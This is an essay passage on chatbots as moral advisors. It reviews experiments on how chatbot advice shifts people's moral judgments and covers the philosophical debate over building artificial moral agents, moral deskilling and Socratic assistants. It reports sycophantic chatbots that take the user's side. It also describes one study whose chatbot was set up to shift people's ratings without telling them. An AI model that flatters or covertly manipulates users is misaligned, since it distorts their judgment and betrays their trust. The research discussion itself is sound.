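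The advice was mostly safe by the researchers' standards. A filter checked each of GPT-4o's messages and replaced any it flagged. On later review, the researchers judged 0.09% of all the messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

### Asking again the next day

Each of these studies followed up a single session, but people who use chatbots for personal matters come back. Whether the effect of one conversation fades may matter less for them, because the next conversation can renew it.

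In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot on five consecutive days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. One group's chatbot had access to earlier sessions, another's had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the person.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind, found that how competent, useful and close to them people felt the chatbot was depended more on repeated use than on the information it had about them. They also found that seeking advice from an AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek advice from other humans. Every group talked to a chatbot, so changes over the five days could partly reflect answering the same questions every day. The study focused mainly on closeness, reliance and disclosure, so it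 provides little evidence on whether anyone's views on right and wrong changed.

### Ordinary chatbots and chatbots set up to push a view

The table sorts these studies by what the researchers had the chatbot do.

| Study | The chatbot's task | Last measurement | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues | Present advice written to favour one side | Same session | Moral judgments |
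| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Argue from one moral theory | Two weeks later | Judgments of the same dilemmas |
| Lyu and colleagues, second study | Argue from one moral theory | Same session | Moral judgments, views on policies and voting intentions |
| Teng and colleagues | Shift the person's rating without saying so | Two weeks later | Ratings of the same scenarios |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Discuss the person's own problem | Two to three weeks later | Reported conduct and well-being |
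| Akbulut and colleagues | Give relationship advice | Fifth day | Attitudes to the chatbot and to advice |

All the evidence here that moral judgments stay changed comes from chatbots researchers set up to push a view. The evidence on conduct comes from a trial of a chatbot much closer to the ordinary product, though it had a safety filter and, for some participants, extra instructions. None of these studies measured both moral judgments and conduct. The trolley experiments used answers ChatGPT gave without being told to take a side, but they measured only immediate judgments.

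The lasting effects may not carry over to ordinary use. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued from the same theory through 20 dilemmas in a row. An ordinary chatbot may tell the same person to speak up one day and to stay out of it another, depending on how they describe the situation, and these opposing influences may largely cancel out.

A sycophantic chatbot tends to take the user's side, which pushes her in the same direction in every quarrel, so the effects wouldn't cancel out in this way. If repetition makes a shift last, people may become more confident over the months that they were right. To find out, researchers could give people an ordinary chatbot to consult about their own quarrels, ask them weeks later whether they still thought they had been right, and ask the other person in each quarrel whether the user had apologized.

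## Whether existing use settles the question of building moral machines

Chatbots already advise people on right and wrong, and experiments show that their advice can change people's judgments. Someone might conclude that the old dispute about building moral machines is over, because companies have built them and the public uses them. The argument would go like this:

1. Chatbots already give moral advice to many people.
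2. Because this advice measurably influences people, chatbots are the machines the dispute was about.
3. Nobody can now withdraw chatbots from this role.
4. So the question whether to build such machines is closed, and only their design remains to be decided.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody discussed here makes all of it, but several make something close to part of it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that developers increasingly deploy language models as artificial moral advisors and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. They infer that testing the models has become critical, which doesn't imply that deploying them was right. Krügel and colleagues expect an AI advisor to become our closest companion, one we carry in our pocket. The idea that moral machines are coming whether we like it or not is older than chatbots. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making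 Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes the machine ethicists Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who called such machines "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable".

The premise that many people already get moral advice from chatbots is almost certainly true, although nobody has counted moral questions separately. The lowest estimate given earlier was that 8 million people a week discussed relationships or personal reflection with ChatGPT in mid-2025. If only one in ten of them got an answer that implied what it would be right to do, that would be 800,000 people a week using one product. The one in ten is an invented figure, but the premise would be false only if the real share were tiny.

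### Whether an advisor is a moral agent

Most of the dispute was about artificial moral agents, and a chatbot that only advises may not be one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define these agents as robots that can reason morally about a situation without real-time input from a human user, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. Their example of a machine outside the dispute is Corti, which listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether a heart attack is likely. They argue that Corti has no moral role, even in a life-and-death setting, because the human operator decides what to do and holds all the responsibility.

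Like Corti, a chatbot leaves the decision to a person, but it may supply the moral judgment itself, while Corti supplies a medical estimate. If an operator had one ambulance for two callers and Corti ranked them by who deserved it more, few people would say Corti had no moral role just because the operator could overrule it. The woman who asks a chatbot whether to tell her friend about the affair hands over a moral judgment of the kind Corti's operators make themselves, even if she makes the final decision.

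In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins and defend building some moral agents. They define these agents as machines that take in information about their surroundings, make ethical judgments on their own, and act on them in complex and novel situations. They exclude Corti because it "merely advises". Yet they say that advisors and conversation bots could qualify, and one of their early examples is MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors on medical ethics.

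These statements are compatible only if giving moral advice counts as acting on a moral judgment. In that case, a chatbot that really makes ethical judgments is a moral agent, whereas no advisor is one if acting requires more than producing words.

Whether existing use settles the question depends on how we define a moral machine, so it's more useful to ask which arguments about moral agents also apply to advisors. The worry that nobody will be responsible for what the machine does seems weaker for an advisor, because a person still decides. The worry that people will lose their moral skills seems stronger, because a chatbot can take over thinking that people do every week about their friends and families, whereas a driverless car that swerves to avoid a child takes over a choice its passenger would hardly ever have practised.

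### Influence without understanding

Influencing people's moral judgments doesn't make a chatbot a moral agent. In the trolley experiments, readers followed a recommendation as readily without reasons as with them. Krügel and colleagues compare following ChatGPT's advice to basing a difficult moral decision on the toss of a possibly unfair coin. A coin that people obeyed would have enormous influence without understanding morality. The influence experiments therefore show how much harm bad advice could do, but they provide very little evidence of whether a chatbot weighs moral considerations.

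In a 2026 Nature paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities called for tests of whether models can produce morally appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The paper distinguishes this ability, moral competence, from moral performance, which is only the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs.

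Suppose a chatbot tells the woman to speak up, and this is good advice. If it gives that advice because her friend is about to buy a house with the partner, it shows some competence. If it does so because most online discussions of cheating end that way, it has only performed well. The difference would appear in a case where the friend has said that she would rather never know. The researchers call competence critical for predicting how a model will behave, establishing how much the public should trust it, and justifying any claim that it has moral qualities.

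UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants. People would need more evidence than plausible-sounding advice before relying on such a model.

The rewording experiments partly tested competence. When the researchers retold Reddit quarrels from another viewpoint, the four models judging them changed about a quarter of their verdicts, so those models were sometimes responding to something other than the morally relevant facts. But stable verdicts alone wouldn't prove competence. A better test would also change one relevant fact at a time and check whether the verdict changes when it should. The cases would have to be new, because a model might have learned the answers to existing ones.

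Researchers also define competence differently. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A model that reached acceptable answers by reproducing statistical patterns might meet that definition but fail DeepMind's. According to Snoswell and colleagues, existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, which tests performance.

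In IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says that chatbots don't reason morally, because they predict the most plausible continuation of a text. But prediction can involve reasoning. One person might predict a judge's next ruling from habit, and another by working through the law. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord told IBM that moral reasoning requires formal versions of ethical theories, codes and laws inside the machine, and that he doesn't know of a precise formal version of even the traffic laws. Formosa and Ryan are more permissive and think that a neural network trained on ethical data could qualify as a moral agent.

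In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) doubt that any computer could be a moral machine. They argue that a computer can draw logical conclusions, but that denying the value of consistency is not a logical mistake. Valuing consistency takes moral judgment, which in turn takes emotional sensitivity. They imagine a man called Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds animals of an unknown species on a beach that look like mussels. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to spare them. They argue that a computer would still treat the animals as mussels, because it relies on criteria somebody set in advance.

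This now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour, because a current chatbot would very probably treat a talking shellfish as a reason to stop cooking. But Lara and Deckers could answer that the chatbot was only imitating a person who had been moved, and neither usage figures nor influence experiments can show whether they would be right.

### Chatbots that act for their users

Developers increasingly have language models carry out tasks for people. Suppose the woman gives a chatbot access to her email and asks it to deal with an invitation to her friend's engagement party. It might accept, decline, or write to the friend about the affair. Each of these is an action, so the objection that the chatbot only advises no longer applies.

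A chatbot that acts may still not have made a moral judgment. If it accepts because her calendar is free that evening, its action has moral consequences, but it has only checked whether she was free. Such a chatbot is closer to the machines in the dispute, but we would still need to test its competence.

The studies of advice are little help here because Cheng and colleagues excluded such tasks from their classification of questions, and the influence experiments measured what people thought after reading or talking. The risk is also different, since a person can reject bad advice but can't take back an email that a friend has already read.

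### Whether chatbots could leave the role

ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time of the follow-up experiment. So a developer can stop a chatbot from taking sides on at least one well-known moral question and still offer the product. The change may be temporary or incomplete, though. Two models from 2024 often took a side when researchers demanded a yes or a no.

Developers can also make verdicts less common in general by prompting or retraining chatbots, as Cheng and colleagues found, so the claim that nobody can change their role is false.

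Removing moral advice altogether would be much harder. Krügel and colleagues point out that a chatbot may fail to recognise a moral problem, and that many everyday decisions contain one. A chatbot that refused to help with any of these decisions would be "fairly useless". For example, if someone asks for help planning a wedding and mentions that she isn't inviting her brother, a chatbot that draws up the seating plan is already going along with that choice.

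One company couldn't withdraw everyone's chatbots, because people have copies of open-weight models on their own computers and the developer can't take those back. Some machines will therefore go on giving moral advice, but it doesn't follow that the most popular products must.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. Such a rule would probably not have stopped today's chatbots, because a company can sell a general assistant for emails and recipes without claiming that it reasons about ethics, and customers will still ask it about their marriages.

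### What existing use leaves open

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Builders put asbestos in millions of homes, but this didn't show that they were right to use it or should continue. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins similarly argue that accepting something doesn't make it acceptable. People accept phones that track their location, but the tracking may still be wrong. Formosa and Ryan, who favour building some moral agents, agree that the inevitability of an outcome is not in itself a reason for it.

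The argument runs together four questions:

- Do machines that give moral advice exist?
- Was it justified to build them?
- Should they go on giving moral advice?
- If so, in what form?

The usage studies show only that people already use chatbots as moral advisors. Whether building the chatbots was justified depends on what developers could have foreseen and on everything else the chatbots do. Someone could think that ChatGPT's help with programming and writing justified its release and still regard its moral advice as a harmful side effect.

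Existing use does matter to whether chatbots should keep giving moral advice, because stopping would take away help that people already have. Some people told Claude that they were asking it because they couldn't get or afford a professional. How much they would lose if a chatbot refused depends on whom they would ask instead, and the company logs don't include that information.

### The reasons for building moral machines

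Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reviewed the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents, rejected them all, and concluded that the burden of proof lies with the builders. Formosa and Ryan answered each objection, but they didn't defend every moral machine. They wanted to ask what sort of machine is appropriate, in what context and for what purpose.

| Reason for building moral agents | Objection | Reply |
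|---|---|---|
| Machines will inevitably face moral situations | So does a therapy dog, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics | A toaster needs no ethics, but a driverless car may have no time to consult a human |
| Moral machines will do less harm | Safety features prevent harm, like the guard on a lawn mower | Safety can't settle whose safety comes first, or whether a patient may refuse medicine |
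| Complex machines are unpredictable, so they need moral skills | Restrict where they operate, like a program that only plays Go | Confining driverless cars would give up many of their benefits |
| The public will trust them | It is unclear whether people should trust the algorithm, the designer or the process | People can trust all three, though moral skills may make a machine harder to predict |
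| They will prevent misuse | A car that won't start for a drinker could trap a woman fleeing violence | A car that can't consider her situation does no better |
| They will judge better than people | This assumes that we know the moral truth and that good judgment needs no emotion | A car may have time to weigh a choice before a crash, when a driver can only react |
| Building them will teach us about morality | People don't reason by ethical theories | MedEthEx's makers say it revealed a principle that nobody had stated |

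Evidence about chatbots bears most directly on the hope that machines would judge better than people. Supporters expected a machine to be impartial, unemotional and consistent. The chatbots in the studies often sided with the user, and many models changed their verdicts when researchers reworded a story or added an emotion to it, so it is no longer safe to assume that a machine will be consistent just because it is a machine. Newer models may do better, and these results are not evidence about a specialised machine with explicit rules.

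The advice to restrict the context also looks less practical for chatbots. A Go program meets no moral problems because it only plays Go, whereas people value a chatbot because it does almost anything. Safety features aren't enough for a chatbot either. When the woman asks about the affair, speaking up could hurt her friend now and silence could hurt her later, so a chatbot that gives a verdict has to weigh one harm against the other. If it declined to answer, it would not be much help to her. On both points, the experience with chatbots supports Formosa and Ryan.

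Existing use favors neither side of the dispute over whether moral machines are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguished between putting a machine in a morally charged situation and delegating a moral role to it, and saw no reason why delegation had to happen. With chatbots, users did the delegating themselves, one question at a time. This shows how easily a machine can acquire a moral role, but it doesn't show that the outcome was inevitable.

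The experiments also weaken the appeal to public trust. People followed advice from sources they rated as less trustworthy, so a machine's influence on people doesn't show that they trust it much or that it deserves their trust.

Such studies cannot settle other parts of the dispute, such as whether there are moral truths for a machine to know, or who ought to be responsible when a machine's judgment leads to harm. Formosa and Ryan think that laws can assign responsibility to makers or owners, as they do for dog owners, but whether that would be fair is a moral question.

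### Losing the practice of judging

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology could devalue the moral skills people need to develop practical wisdom and a good character, much as automation devalued the practical skills of machinists and artisans in the twentieth century. This concern applies to chatbots even if their advice is good. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

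If the woman takes every quarrel to a chatbot, she gets less practice at noticing what matters and imagining how the other person feels. After some years she may find it hard to decide anything alone. She may also become worse at recognising bad advice, which is the skill she most needs if she relies on an advisor.

Vallor also thinks the same technologies could help people develop their moral skills, but that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this. Someone who has never thought carefully about their own quarrels might well start doing so with a chatbot.

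Formosa and Ryan consider deskilling a reason to be cautious about moral machines, rather than a reason not to build them. They say it becomes a problem only if the machines are widespread and people hand over much of their moral work. Even then, people could practise through their relationships, decisions about how to live, literature and video games. This reply works better for driverless cars than for chatbots, because people ask chatbots about those same relationships and decisions.

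They also argue that it would be perverse to refuse to create better moral decision makers just so we can keep making worse choices ourselves. That argument is strong if the machine really is better. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would still object because, like Aristotle, they think that practicing moral reasoning may be part of a good life. If so, a person loses something when she leaves that reasoning to a machine, however good its answers are.

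We don't know whether chatbots cause deskilling. Cheng and colleagues say they did not directly measure the risks to people's autonomy and competence. Using a flattering chatbot for three weeks made no significant difference to people's intellectual humility, but that is a short time in which to lose a skill. The experiments in which people's judgments stayed changed for two weeks don't settle the question either, because people can change their views and still reason as well as before. A proper test would have people judge unfamiliar problems on their own before and after a year of regular chatbot use, and compare them with people who had used chatbots less.

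### A machine that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose a design meant to avoid deskilling. They compare three ways AI could improve people's moral conduct. In what they call exhaustive enhancement, the machine decides and people obey. They reject this partly because people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow, and partly because fixed rules would end moral progress. If nineteenth-century designers had built such a machine, it might still be enforcing their views on slavery and the role of women.

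In auxiliary enhancement, as in Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, the user supplies the values and the machine works out what follows from them. Lara and Deckers object that the user still does too little. She needn't understand how her values lead to the advice, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. The machine also doesn't encourage her to question her initial values.

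They prefer a Socratic assistant, which examines the user's own reasoning in a dialogue. She proposes a solution, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and she makes the final decision. If the woman said, "I should tell her, because friends don't keep secrets," an assistant of this kind could help in several ways:

- **Facts:** ask whether she saw the partner with someone else or only heard a rumour.
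- **Concepts:** ask whether keeping quiet about something is the same as keeping a secret.
- **Logic:** point out that last month she kept another friend's secret and called it loyalty.
- **Ethical debate:** describe the main philosophical positions, and tell her if her view is far from common sense or the law.
- **Her own condition:** warn her that she has slept badly or not eaten, since both can impair judgment.
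- **Action:** help her plan how to break the news once she has decided.

An earlier educational program did something similar with the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted to stop his treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. Every so often the program asked whether the doctors should let him die, then showed students material that might make them reconsider.

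A chatbot can already do most of what is on the list if asked, but people seldom ask. In the collections that Cheng and colleagues studied, over 90% of the questions about judging were requests for a verdict. The Socratic assistant depends on the user offering her own view first, whereas someone who types "Was I wrong?" leaves that to the chatbot. In a Nautilus interview, apparently from soon after ChatGPT became famous, a researcher said that no company had yet developed the assistant commercially, though some had contacted Lara about it.

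Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves. A chatbot that asked three questions and then steered everyone to the right answer would fail this standard. Someone who cares mainly about how the user treats a friend might disagree, and prefer a chatbot that reliably got people to do the right thing.

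Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to start without any values from its designers, which is probably impossible. Their assistant presses users to make their judgments consistent, but they argue that valuing consistency is a moral judgment, not a matter of logic. The assistant's choice of questions can also influence what users decide. "Wouldn't you want to know?" nudges the woman towards telling her friend, and "Is it your place to tell her?" towards silence. An assistant that asked both would still have to choose which to ask first.
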